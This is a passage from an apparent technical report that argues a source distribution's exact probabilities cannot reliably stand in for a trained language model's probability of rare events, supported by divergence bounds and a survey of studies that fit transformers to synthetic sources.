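Since exact calculation supplies the source's probability for an event, it is tempting to score estimators against that number directly. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An estimator of the trained model's behaviour targets p_M(E).
2. The forward algorithm and its relatives give p_S(E) exactly.
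3. Training makes p_M close to p_S.
4. So p_S(E) can serve as the ground truth.

Premise 1 only states what the estimator is for, and premise 2 holds for sources and events that allow exact calculation. Premise 3 is the weak one, because a model can be close to its source on average but far from it on the strings that make up E.

### What a small loss gap guarantees

In training, "close" means a small loss gap, KL(p_S ‖ p_M). To see what this implies for one event, discard everything about a string except whether it belongs to E. The source and the model then become two biased coins. Discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use it in this two-outcome form:

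kl(p_S(E), p_M(E)) ≤ KL(p_S ‖ p_M)

where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

Suppose the loss gap for a whole string is 0.02 nats. For strings of 100 tokens, that is only 0.0002 nats per token. The inequality then allows p_M(E) to lie anywhere in these ranges:

| p_S(E) | Lowest p_M(E) | Highest p_M(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.00053 | 0.044 |
| 0.001 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.024 |
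| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | practically zero | 0.0198 |

For an event with probability 0.1, the source's probability is within a factor of two of the trained model's. The last row shows the two-state example's run of seven x's in tokens 2 to 8, for which the upper limit on the trained model's probability is ten million times the source's.

A sharper inequality wouldn't help, because models exist at both ends of the range. One model copies the source, except that 1.98% of the time it produces a string from E instead, and its loss gap is 0.02 nats. Another makes E a million times too rare but is otherwise perfect, and its loss gap is only 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Training is unlikely to produce the first model, but a small loss gap doesn't rule it out.

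When E is rare under both distributions and the model makes it r times as likely as the source does, the loss gap must be at least about

p_S(E) × (r − 1 − ln r)

This comes to 0.31 p_S(E) if the model makes the event twice as likely as the source does, and 0.19 p_S(E) if it makes it half as likely. To guarantee that p_M(E) is within a factor of two of 2 × 10⁻⁹, the whole-string gap must therefore be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) construct a family of models with one adjustable parameter for which, in the worst case, a learner given n strings of H tokens has at least a one-in-four chance of a loss gap of H/(4n) or more. With 100-token strings, H/(4n) is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ only if there are more than 6 × 10¹⁰ training strings. A training set of that size would contain the seven x's more than a hundred times, so the event would no longer be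 rare enough to need the guarantee.

Theorems about what transformers can represent don't help to defend premise 3. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, prove that for strings of fixed length T, some choice of parameters gives a KL divergence of at most T(−log(1−α) + 2η), for any α between 0 and 1 and any positive η. With T = 100, α = 0.0001 and η = 0.00005, that is 0.02 nats. The theorem assumes that the transformer is expressive enough, and it doesn't show that training will find the parameters. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) gives exact constructions for sources in which the next token depends only on the last few, but they require attention that can ignore a position completely. For ordinary attention, it contains only a conjecture about approximation. The table above already assumes a gap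 of 0.02 nats, so proving that such a gap is attainable doesn't change what the table shows about the rare event.

The KL divergence is only an average, so Chen and colleagues suggest looking at the whole distribution of log(p_S/p_M) over strings from the source. Their *coverage profile* is the probability that a string from the source is at least N times less likely under the model. They show that this probability is at most KL/(ln N − 1). With a gap of 0.02 nats and N = 10,000, at most 0.24% of the source's text can be underestimated that badly. This limits the error on ordinary text, but not on an event with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is more than a million times smaller than 0.24%. The model could underestimate every string in that event by a factor of 10,000 and still satisfy the bound. A lower KL divergence also doesn't guarantee better coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models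 on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse.

### Two small distortions

The two-state example shows how little a trained model's loss can rise when it gets the probability of a rare event wrong. Seven x's in tokens 2 to 8 need one step of probability 0.002 and then six of probability 0.1.

Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives 0.11 instead of 0.1 for an x after any x, scaling the other tokens' probabilities to fit. The event becomes 1.1⁶ = 1.77 times too likely. Suppose instead that the model is perfect except after three or more x's in a row, where it gives another x a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. This affects tokens 5 to 8, so the event becomes 10⁴ times too rare.

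A lemma in Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021), *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, gives the amount each change adds to the total KL divergence. For each context, multiply how often the source reaches it by the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions there; the total is the sum of these products. In long texts, one token in 255 is an x, and one position in 25,500 follows three or more x's in a row.

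| Probability of x in the model | Loss per affected prediction | Affected positions | Loss per token | Error in p_M(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 after any x | 0.00052 | 1 in 255 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.77 times too high |
| 0.01 after three or more x's | 0.144 | 1 in 25,500 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 times too low |

The source's entropy is about 0.36 nats per token, so either change raises the loss by less than 0.002%. The two increases differ by less than a factor of three, although one error is trivial by the standards of current estimators and the other is enormous. Even with an extremely accurate measurement of the loss gap, one could not tell which of these models one had.

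Small errors also compound. If the model gives another x a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.1 after every x, it makes a run of seventeen x's 4.6 times too likely, because the error is multiplied sixteen times. Lengthening a pattern to make an event rarer therefore tends to make the source's probability a less accurate estimate of the model's, and plain sampling can't check the estimate when the event is that rare.

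### Events missing from the training text

An event with probability p is missing from n training strings with probability about e^(−np), which is also the chance that n plain samples contain no hits. An event with probability 1/n is missing 37% of the time, and one ten times rarer is missing 90% of the time. So 1/n is a rough threshold below which the training set usually contains no examples of the event.

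Chen and colleagues describe the simplest possible learner, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by its frequency in the data. If the data contain no "yes", the estimate is zero and the KL divergence is infinite. A transformer, by contrast, uses the same parameters in many contexts, so it can give a sensible probability to a string it has never seen. The probability it gives an unseen event depends on how it generalises from other strings.

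In ten million training strings of 100 tokens from the two-state source, the expected number with x's in all of tokens 2 to 8 is 0.02, so the event is almost certainly absent. Seven x's in a row would appear somewhere in about three strings, and pairs of x's would appear about 380,000 times. If a learner knew that the chance of another x is the same after every x, it could use those pairs to estimate that chance to within about 0.15%, and the product of the six such factors in a run of seven to within about 1%. With that assumption, the training text contains ample evidence about an event that almost certainly never occurs in it.

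Without some such assumption, the task is impossible in general. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove that no method can estimate the total probability of the outcomes missing from a sample to a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples although the unseen probability in one is 1.4 times that in the other. These are variants of the geometric distribution, in which each outcome is less likely than the one before by a fixed factor. Run lengths in the two-state example are also geometrically distributed. Mossel and Ohannessian add that estimation is possible when the tail has a known parametric form.

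A hidden Markov model has such a form, but the transformer is not given it. The transformer might learn the rule "0.1 after every x", or it might learn that runs longer than three hardly ever continue. The thousands of runs of four in the training text are some evidence against the second rule. The text contains very little evidence about runs of eight or more, so a model could treat those in almost any way without a noticeable effect on its loss.

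### Strings the source can never produce

For a structural zero, p_S(E) is exactly zero, but p_M(E) almost never is. A language model turns scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token gets some probability in every context. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) shows how to build a network that reproduces a finite automaton exactly, but with softmax the construction needs scores of minus infinity. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) extends exact constructions to nondeterministic automata, either by using scores of minus infinity again or by replacing softmax with *sparsemax*, which can return true zeros. Neither option is available in ordinary training, which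 uses softmax with finite scores.

Training also encourages the model to leave a little probability on impossible tokens. The loss on a token is −log of its probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, whereas leaving a little probability on impossible tokens adds almost nothing to the loss. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, therefore describe a trained model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution, with weight λ, and a nearly uniform one, with weight 1 − λ. This idealisation allows a rough calculation. With λ = 0.9999 and three tokens, the model in the two-state example would give x a probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ as the first token of a string, which would add about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ nats to the loss per string.

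If an estimator returned 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for this event, it would match the model's probability, but its logarithmic error against the source's probability of zero would be infinite. Events that consist entirely of structural zeros are easy to leave out, but events that are only partly impossible are harder to handle. For example, the source gives "at least seven x's in a row within the first eight tokens" a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, all of it from tokens 2 to 8, because no string can start with x. The model can also produce this event by starting with x. If it then continued with probability 0.1 for each further x, this route would add only 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹, or less than 2% of the source's total. If it got stuck repeating x and continued with probability 0.9, the route would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 9,000 times the source's total.

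The training loss doesn't depend on which of these two continuations the model gives, because no training string starts with x. The source doesn't define a correct continuation of x either, because the forward algorithm would have to divide zero by zero. Hewitt and colleagues give an example of this kind of derailment, using a model that predicts each word from the previous four, to which they added a little uniform noise. Its text turned into nonsense as soon as it sampled a word that had zero probability under the original model.

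### When the model always gives its top-ranked token

In Wu and Hilton's setting, the input is random and the model outputs its top-ranked token. Here the source can supply the inputs, and the standard of comparison is the *ideal predictor*, a program that ranks tokens by the source's exact next-token probabilities. The event is that the top-ranked token is some target t.

If the source is a deterministic automaton, the text so far determines its state, and each state has its own most likely next token. A finite automaton can then recognise the inputs on which the ideal predictor answers t, and the probability of such an input is easy to compute. A nondeterministic source may have infinitely many next-token distributions, in which case there may be no such automaton. The two-state example is nondeterministic, but the ideal predictor always answers a because a always has a probability of at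 least 0.7.

In this setting, the two event probabilities can agree exactly even though the underlying distributions differ. If the ideal predictor's top token leads every other token by some margin, and the model's error on each token's probability is less than half that margin, then the model has the same top token. If this holds for every input, the event probabilities are equal. The sampled-response setting has no such guarantee.

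The source's probability cannot reliably stand in for the trained model's when two tokens are nearly tied. For example, an automaton might have a state that one input in a million reaches, where token a has probability 0.501 and token b has 0.499. If b is never the top token in any other state, the ideal predictor never outputs b, but a model that swaps the two probabilities outputs it once in a million inputs. The swap increases the expected loss by only 8 × 10⁻⁶ nats in that state, or 8 × 10⁻¹² nats per input on average. A transformer may also represent the same state slightly differently after different prefixes, so it could swap the tokens on only some of these inputs. Its probability of outputting b could then be anything from zero to one in a million.

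Choosing a source without near-ties helps, but a small loss gap still doesn't guarantee that the model's top token always matches the source's. If the ideal probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the model's probabilities must shift at least to a tie before the top token changes, which adds at least 0.37 nats to the expected loss on that input. An average gap of 0.0002 nats on this prediction therefore still allows a change on about one input in 1,800. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹ under the source, one wrong answer per billion inputs could double its probability under the trained model.

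### Bounds based on Rényi divergence

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) discuss a similar problem in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, using a record of 124 lithium-ion battery failures, very few of which lie in the tails. A model fitted to such data may describe typical batteries well but predict early failures unreliably. They argue that bounding a rare event's probability requires controlling all the moments of the log-ratio between the two distributions, whereas the KL divergence controls only its mean.

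The *Rényi divergence* provides this control. It has an adjustable order α, and van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define it as

D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1/(α−1)) × ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, it gives more and more weight to the strings for which P(x)/Q(x) is largest, and at infinite order it is simply the logarithm of the largest ratio. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derive bounds that hold for every event. In the notation used here, for any α above 1,

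ln p_M(E) ≤ ((α−1)/α) × [ln p_S(E) + D_α(p_M ‖ p_S)]

ln p_M(E) ≥ (α/(α−1)) × ln p_S(E) − D_α(p_S ‖ p_M)

Low orders are of little use for very rare events. At α = 2, even with a divergence close to zero, the upper bound for an event of probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ is about its square root, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22,000 times too high. Reducing this excess to a factor of two requires an order of about 30, and the divergence of that order loosens the bound further.

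At infinite order, the bounds depend only on the largest and smallest ratios of the model's probabilities to the source's. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, call this version cruder than the optimised one, but it can work well when the worst ratio is small. One example is the model that gives 0.11 after every x. The event depends only on the first eight tokens, so only the probabilities of eight-token strings matter. The model gives each of these strings between 0.97 and 1.77 times its probability under the source, so p_M(E) must lie between 0.97 and 1.77 times p_S(E). The true value is at the upper end of this range.

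That calculation required knowing the distortion in advance. Doing the same for a trained transformer would require a bound on the ratio in every context the source can reach, which no finite set of test strings can provide. Estimating a high-order divergence by sampling is no easier than the original problem. For the model that gives 0.01 after three x's, the strings in E have a ratio p_S/p_M of 10⁴. At order 30 the calculation raises this ratio to the power 29, so strings with a total probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ contribute around 10¹⁰⁷ to the average. A million sampled strings would probably include none of them, and the estimated divergence would look small.

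Structural zeros cause a further problem for the upper bound. A softmax model gives every string some probability, so D_α(p_M ‖ p_S) is infinite at every order above 1 whenever there are strings the source can't produce. One could apply the bound only to the possible strings and add the probability of the impossible ones separately, but that probability would have to come from the model. Rényi bounds therefore clarify what premise 3 would have to mean for rare events, but they don't provide a practical way to establish it.

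### Estimator error and model error

When someone scores an estimate p̂(E) against the source's probability, the result mixes two errors:

ln(p̂(E) / p_S(E)) = ln(p̂(E) / p_M(E)) + ln(p_M(E) / p_S(E))

The left-hand side is the apparent error. The first term on the right is the *estimator error*, which the test is meant to measure, and the second is the *model error*, which the estimator doesn't cause.

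Estimators can be ranked wrongly if they are judged against p_S(E) instead of p_M(E), even when they are all tested on the same model and so share the same model error. Suppose p_M(E) is 1.77 times p_S(E). An estimator that returns p_M(E) exactly appears to be 77% too high. One that returns 0.6 p_M(E) appears to be only 6% too high, so it ranks as more accurate even though it is 40% too low.

Averaging over many events may not help, because model errors may well be related to estimator errors. Unrelated model errors with a mean of zero would add the same expected amount to every estimator's squared log-ratio score and leave the ranking unchanged. As an example of related errors, suppose an estimator measures how often one or two x's lead to another and assumes that longer runs behave alike. For the model that gives 0.01 after three x's, it would return about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which matches the source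 but is 10,000 times too high for the model. An estimator that detected the change in behaviour would appear to be 10,000 times too low. Scoring against the source thus favours estimators that assume the model has learned the regular pattern over those that detect when it hasn't, although the latter are more useful for finding unexpected rare behaviour.

p_S(E) is still the right reference if the question is what the model *should* have learned, in which case the model error is the quantity of interest. It is also the right reference for someone who uses a trained model to learn about the source, say to estimate how often a rare pattern occurs in the kind of text the model was trained on. That person cares about the combined error and has no reason to separate its parts. But Wu and Hilton and the other researchers who build these estimators want to know what a particular model will do, and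 even a correct p_S(E) may differ from that model's probability of E.

The source's probability could still serve as an approximate reference for a particular event if separate evidence showed that the model error was small compared with the differences between estimators. For example, suppose one estimator is 10% too high and another is 40% too high. A model error of a few per cent would not change which one looks more accurate, but an error of 30% could. The loss gap can't show that the error is small enough, so the evidence has to come from measuring p_M(E) itself or the next-token probabilities that produce it.

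## How closely trained models match their source on average

Several groups have trained networks on text from a known source and measured the average distance between the network's distribution and the source's. This distance shows how closely trained networks match a source in practice and which sources are easy to fit, both of which matter when choosing a source for testing estimators. It can't establish the model's probability for a rare event. The studies use different units, so the main figures below also appear in nats per token (one bit is 0.693 nats).

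### A grammar derived from books

Jumelet and Zuidema generated 7.5 million sentences, or 97 million tokens, from their grammar of 2.5 million rules and trained several small networks on them. The best of those that predict the next token was a transformer of the GPT-2 type with eight layers and 12.7 million parameters. Its *perplexity*, which is the exponential of its average loss per token, was 192.8. The grammar's own perplexity, the lowest any model could reach, was 183.1. The logarithm of the ratio gives the loss gap:

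ln(192.8 / 183.1) ≈ 0.052 nats per token

The sentences average about 13 tokens, so the gap for a whole sentence is roughly 0.67 nats. That is more than thirty times the whole-string gap of 0.02 nats assumed in the earlier calculations, and even that smaller gap left rare events almost unconstrained.

The model's log probabilities also correlated closely with the grammar's, with an R² of 97.0% and a Spearman rank correlation of 98.4%. Both measures can be high even when some of the model's probabilities are far off. R² measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of numbers, whatever the line's slope. If every log probability in the model were 1.1 times the grammar's, R² would be 100%, but a token that the grammar makes 100,000 times less likely than another would be about 316,000 times less likely in the model. Rank correlation is unaffected by any distortion that preserves the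 order.

Exact prefix probabilities were slow to compute, so this comparison uses only 1,100 token probabilities. If the grammar's log probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 nats (a guess), the 3% of variance that R² leaves unexplained corresponds to errors of about 0.5 nats on individual tokens. The standard error of the gap would then be about 0.016 nats, nearly a third of the gap.

The evaluation also skipped words that occurred fewer than five times in the training text. The networks' vocabulary excluded these words, which left 23,921 of the grammar's 54,497. If Jumelet and Zuidema didn't correct the grammar's probabilities for their limits on sentence length, the true optimum is somewhat below 183.1 and the gap is wider than it looks.

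Models that predict the next token were still improving at the full 7.5 million sentences. A known source can supply as much text as needed, so the gap could probably fall below 0.052 nats with more training data. Models trained to fill in a masked word using the words on both sides stopped improving at around 500,000 sentences and ended further from their optimum, with a perplexity of 71.1 compared with an optimal 63.9.

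The gap also depends on the amount of nesting in a grammar. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) shows that the KL divergence from a recursive grammar grows without limit as the expected number of recursions approaches one. In the small grammar that splits S with probability 0.4, a derivation uses five rules on average. Raising that probability to 0.49 increases the average to fifty, so a model that made the same small error at each rule would have ten times the gap.

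### Random automata

Finding out what makes a source hard to learn requires comparing more than one grammar. Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, generated 2,100 random deterministic automata, each with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They drew 20,000 strings from each and trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers on them. Recurrent networks read a string one token at a time and keep a summary of what they have read, much as an automaton keeps its state.

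They estimated the KL divergence for whole strings by subtracting the automaton's exact entropy from the network's average loss on test strings. They then used linear regression to relate this estimate to properties of the automaton and the network. The first row of the table gives the predicted divergence when every property is at its average, and each other row gives the change in that prediction when one property rises by one standard deviation.

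| Property | Recurrent networks (bits) | Transformers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All at their averages | 8.72 | 13.5 |
| Expected string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Entropy | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Number of symbols | +0.22 (not significant) | +2.10 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Width of the network | −0.63 | −2.76 |

The *rank* measures how varied the automaton's next-symbol distributions are. Each state has a list of scores, one per symbol, which softmax turns into probabilities. The rank is the smallest number of lists from which every state's list can be built by scaling and adding. Borenstein and colleagues prove that a network can match an automaton exactly only if its final representation has at least as many dimensions as the rank. Consistent with this, the regression shows that both kinds of network do worse as the rank increases and better as their width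 increases.

Length has an effect partly because the divergence of a whole string adds up the errors at all its positions, which makes the total larger for longer strings even if the error per token stays the same. The negative effect of entropy is more surprising. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that a truly random automaton is trivial to imitate, and that one with more structure is harder. Length and entropy also tend to rise together, which makes their separate coefficients hard to interpret.

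The absolute numbers look poor. The automata's expected string lengths were at most 46 symbols, so 13.5 bits is at least 0.2 nats per token, about four times Jumelet and Zuidema's gap. But the networks were small and were trained with untuned settings for two passes over a modest dataset. The test also probably overstates the divergence, because the training and test sets shared no strings, which can exclude the most common strings from the test set.

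A source that produces a run of a's and stops with probability ½ before each one has an entropy of 2 bits. If the empty string and "a" are in the training set, a perfect copy of the source has an average loss of 4 bits on the remaining strings, so its divergence would appear to be 2 bits. This bias is worst for low-entropy sources, whose strings repeat most often, and might account for some of the apparent benefit of entropy. The regression is therefore better evidence about which automata are relatively hard than about how closely a network can match one.

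### Sources that change with every sequence

Some experiments draw a new source for each training sequence, so the model has to infer the source from the text so far. The best possible predictor is Bayesian. It averages the next-token probabilities of all the candidate sources, weighting each source by its probability given the text. Here the whole mixture counts as the source, and the Bayesian predictor gives its exact next-token probabilities.

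*Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaHMM, a benchmark built from 12,288 hidden Markov models, each with 20 hidden states and 50 tokens. Together they form one hidden Markov model with 245,760 states. No transitions connect the component models, so the forward algorithm can run on each one separately, which keeps the exact calculation feasible.

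The transformers had between 1.1 million and 25 million parameters and were trained on sequences of 200 tokens. The error at each position was the average of two KL divergences, one from the Bayesian predictor to the transformer and one in the opposite direction. The second divergence penalises a model for putting probability on tokens that the source makes very unlikely. It is infinite where the source gives a token zero probability (a structural zero), unless the program replaces the zeros with small numbers.

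The fit was almost perfect at the start of a sequence, got worse over the next few tokens, and then improved steadily towards a plateau. Larger models quickly converged at late positions, but the early dip in fit remained at every size. Training on sequences of random length, which gives more weight to early positions, didn't significantly help. Gagnon and colleagues attribute the dip to ambiguity. The first few tokens have few possible histories, so a model can memorise them. Soon there are too many histories to memorise but still too little text to identify the source, so an accurate prediction has to average over many candidate sources.

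In rare-event tests, the model's error on the same pattern could differ between early and late positions in a string. Using a single fixed source should reduce this difficulty because the model doesn't have to distinguish among thousands of candidate sources, though it may still have to infer the hidden state.

More recent results show a much smaller gap. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compared transformers with the Bayesian predictor on six kinds of source. In one of the hardest, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of symbols from two independent Markov chains, and the table matching pairs to tokens is hidden and changes with every sequence. The paper measured *regret*, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the current sequence's source completely. Even the Bayesian predictor has some regret, because it has to infer the source.

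| Predictor, after 1,024 tokens | Regret (bits per token) | Gap to Bayes (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, knowing how the sources are built | 0.0378 | 0 |
| Bayesian, treating the tokens as one ordinary Markov chain | 0.124 | 0.060 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.1430, 0.1335 | 0.073, 0.066 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.0402, 0.0397 | 0.0017, 0.0013 |

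The two-layer models did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the pairing. The eight-layer models learned almost all of the structure, and their remaining gap is about a thirtieth of Jumelet and Zuidema's. A gap of 0.0015 nats at every position would still add up to 0.15 nats over 100 tokens.

In another test, with 64 tokens and transition probabilities that share an unknown common pattern, Feder and Urbanke report gaps below 0.007 bits for eight-layer models. They fixed some of the source's parameters for this test, but the Bayesian predictor still allowed for all their possible values. The gap is therefore only a difference between two losses and can be negative. A gap near zero shows that the two predictors do about equally well, but their probabilities may still differ.

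A model's closeness to the Bayesian predictor also depends on whether it was trained for the source. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the token labels of another product source, a two-layer transformer's regret after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits per token, almost the same as the Bayesian predictor's 2.299. Both predicted the scrambled text badly, and in the same way. An exact calculation for a tested model should therefore use the whole mixture that produced its training text.

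D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, looked at how a transformer arrives at such predictions. Their sequences came from Markov chains over five symbols in which the next symbol depends on the previous two, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. Suppose the pair "ab" has occurred three times so far and c has never followed it. Plain counting gives c a probability of zero. When all transition distributions are equally likely in advance, the Bayesian answer adds one to every count:

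p(c | ab) = (0 + 1) / (3 + 5) = 0.125

Trained two-layer transformers came close to this estimate. In the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues describe, the first layer copies the two preceding symbols to each position. The second layer compares the current pair with every earlier pair and collects the symbols that followed, giving most weight to full matches and less to partial ones. A marker at the start of the sequence can add a constant to every count. The partial matches and the added constant each give some probability to continuations that haven't yet occurred.

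When pairs with the same last symbol tended to have similar continuations, the transformers used that too, and predicted better than adding any fixed amount to the counts. The results appear as curves, measured at the last token of each sequence. They cover only mildly unusual tokens, because after 64 symbols the add-one estimate can't fall below about 1/67. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a similar ability with grammars. Its transformer's output closely matched a simple grammar when given text from that grammar, and was closer to a more complex grammar when given text from the complex one.

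### A theorem on near-lossless prediction

Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, prove that a suitably trained transformer can come arbitrarily close to the ideal predictor, even though the tokens may depend on the whole past, as in the two-state example. The quantitative version of the result covers hidden processes with finitely many states, where each state depends on the previous N. An ordinary hidden Markov model has N = 1.

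The theorem has three standing assumptions. Every state must emit every token with a density of at least some q > 0 relative to a fixed reference distribution. If tokens lie on a continuous scale, emission densities must vary smoothly. When the proof divides that scale into cells, each cell must have a reference probability of at least some μ > 0. For a finite vocabulary, each cell can be a single token, and every emission probability is then at least qμ.

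The result limits the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. For a transformer that reads the last M tokens and trains on K sequences, the expected distance from the true next-token distribution is, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, at most

α^⌊M/N⌋ + (1 + 2M/q) L/s + (1 + √2) √(R^M C / (qμK)) + η/√2

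The first term is the error from ignoring everything before the last M tokens. It shrinks quickly if α is below one, as it is when the starting state soon stops affecting the source. The second is the error from rounding tokens to cells, where L measures smoothness and s the fineness of the cells. It can be made negligible for a finite vocabulary. The third comes from limited data, where R is the number of distinct tokens and C is a factor that grows only slowly with M and 1/δ. The last term covers imperfect attention and the rounding of the network's internal values and weights.

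Small probabilities make the bound worse in two places, since q and μ appear in the denominators, but the heavier cost is a condition on the amount of training data:

K ≥ 8 (qμ)^(−M) × (M ln R + ln(3/δ))

The two-state example violates the first assumption because the calm state never emits x. Suppose it instead emits x with probability 0.001 and a with probability 0.899. Then qμ = 0.001 and α is about 0.69, so reducing the memory term below 0.01 takes a window of 13 tokens. With δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 1.5 × 10⁴¹ training sequences, and halving the smallest emission probability would multiply this by 8,192. The theorem requires this many so that every possible window of 13 tokens occurs often enough in the training data, including windows made up entirely of the rarest token, which puts sources with rare events close to the worst case.

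Akman and colleagues train by searching a grid of possible weights with dynamic programming, which finds the best setting on the grid, whereas ordinary training follows gradients and has no such guarantee. Their numerical tests used at most 400 training sequences and mostly two-token contexts, yet one set of runs took 90 hours. The theorem shows that near-lossless prediction is possible in principle, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is for a transformer trained in the usual way.

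Total variation is also an absolute measure. After a long run of a's, the original two-state source gives x a probability of about 0.00275. A model that never produced x there could differ from the source by only about 0.00275 in total variation, yet it would assign zero probability to every event that requires an x at that point.

### Beliefs about the hidden state

The forward algorithm predicts the next token from a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. If a trained transformer tracks the same belief, that is some evidence that it has learned the source's mechanism as well as its common strings.

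Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this with small hidden Markov models. One has three states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal. They fed a trained transformer the possible input sequences, recorded 64 internal numbers at each position, and fitted a linear map from those numbers to the correct belief. The fractal was clearly visible in the map's output. It emerged gradually during training and was more accurate when the loss was lower. It still appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, but disappeared when they shuffled which beliefs were paired with which inputs.

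A second source has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give identical next-token predictions. The distances between the transformer's internal representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. The representations therefore contained information about later tokens that the transformer didn't need to predict the next one. Shai and colleagues had to combine all the layers to find the pattern in these distances. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how attention builds this pattern.

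This evidence is encouraging but indirect for rare events. A model that tracks beliefs may handle an unfamiliar string correctly, because many strings lead to similar beliefs. But the fit is measured by mean squared error, which errors in small probabilities barely change. After a long run of a's, the correct belief gives the alarm state a probability of about 0.01375. If the model's value were ten times smaller, the squared error would be only 0.00015, but a prediction based on that value would give x a tenth of its correct probability. A linear map fitted by the experimenter also shows only that the information is present in the network, and the network's own output layer may use it less accurately.

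### What each measure averages over

| Study | Measure | Average taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Jumelet and Zuidema | Perplexity and correlations | 1,100 tokens, excluding the rarest words |
| Borenstein and colleagues | KL divergence of whole strings | Sampled strings absent from the training set |
| Gagnon and colleagues | KL divergence in both directions, by position | Sampled histories of each length |
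| Feder and Urbanke | Extra loss, by position | Sampled sequences and source parameters |
| D'Angelo and colleagues | KL divergence from the true transition probabilities | The last token of sampled sequences |
| Akman and colleagues | Total variation distance | Histories drawn from the source |
| Shai and colleagues | Squared error of beliefs | Input sequences |

All of these measures except the belief regression use histories that the source generates, so a history that occurs once in a billion strings barely affects the result. Measuring the divergence in both directions can detect a token that the model produces too often after an ordinary history, but not what the model does after a history that never comes up.

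For example, the smallest gap in Feder and Urbanke's hidden-table test is over 200 times larger than the loss from the earlier distortion, which made a run of seven x's 10,000 times too rare. That gap could easily include an error of the same kind. A sample of 1,100 tokens, like Jumelet and Zuidema's, would contain on average only 0.04 positions where the distortion had any effect.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues split the whole-string KL divergence by grouping its terms according to the state that a deterministic automaton has reached. Dividing a state's share by the expected number of visits to it gives the average error per visit, even for a state that the source hardly ever reaches. The two-state example isn't deterministic, but one could group its positions by the number of x's immediately before them. The distortion would then appear as a divergence of 0.144 nats in every group with three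 or more x's.

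## How trained models treat rare strings and rare transitions

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) sorts a model's errors by the rarity of each string, whereas most studies average them over ordinary text. Its models are from the GPT-2 generation, but it is still the most direct comparison between the tail of a language model and that of a known source.

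### Strings from a neural source

LeBrun and colleagues used as their source a GPT-2-medium transformer that they had trained from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text. They sampled from it at a *temperature* of 0.85, dividing the scores by 0.85 before the softmax, which makes likely tokens a little more likely. Like any transformer, it gives exact probabilities for single strings but not for events.

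LeBrun and colleagues trained GPT-2 models and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) on a million strings from this source, then scored 500,000 new ones. The error on a string x was

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_S(x)

which is negative when the model underestimates the string. The models underestimated most of the test strings, and the rarer the string, the larger the shortfall. GPT-2-medium did slightly better than GPT-2-small, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

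By about the fifth pass through the data, GPT-2-medium gave the strings in its training set almost exactly their source probabilities, whether they were rare or common. On new strings the error never disappeared, and it stayed larger for rare strings than for common ones. The network could therefore fit the rare strings it was trained on, but it didn't generalise correctly to others.

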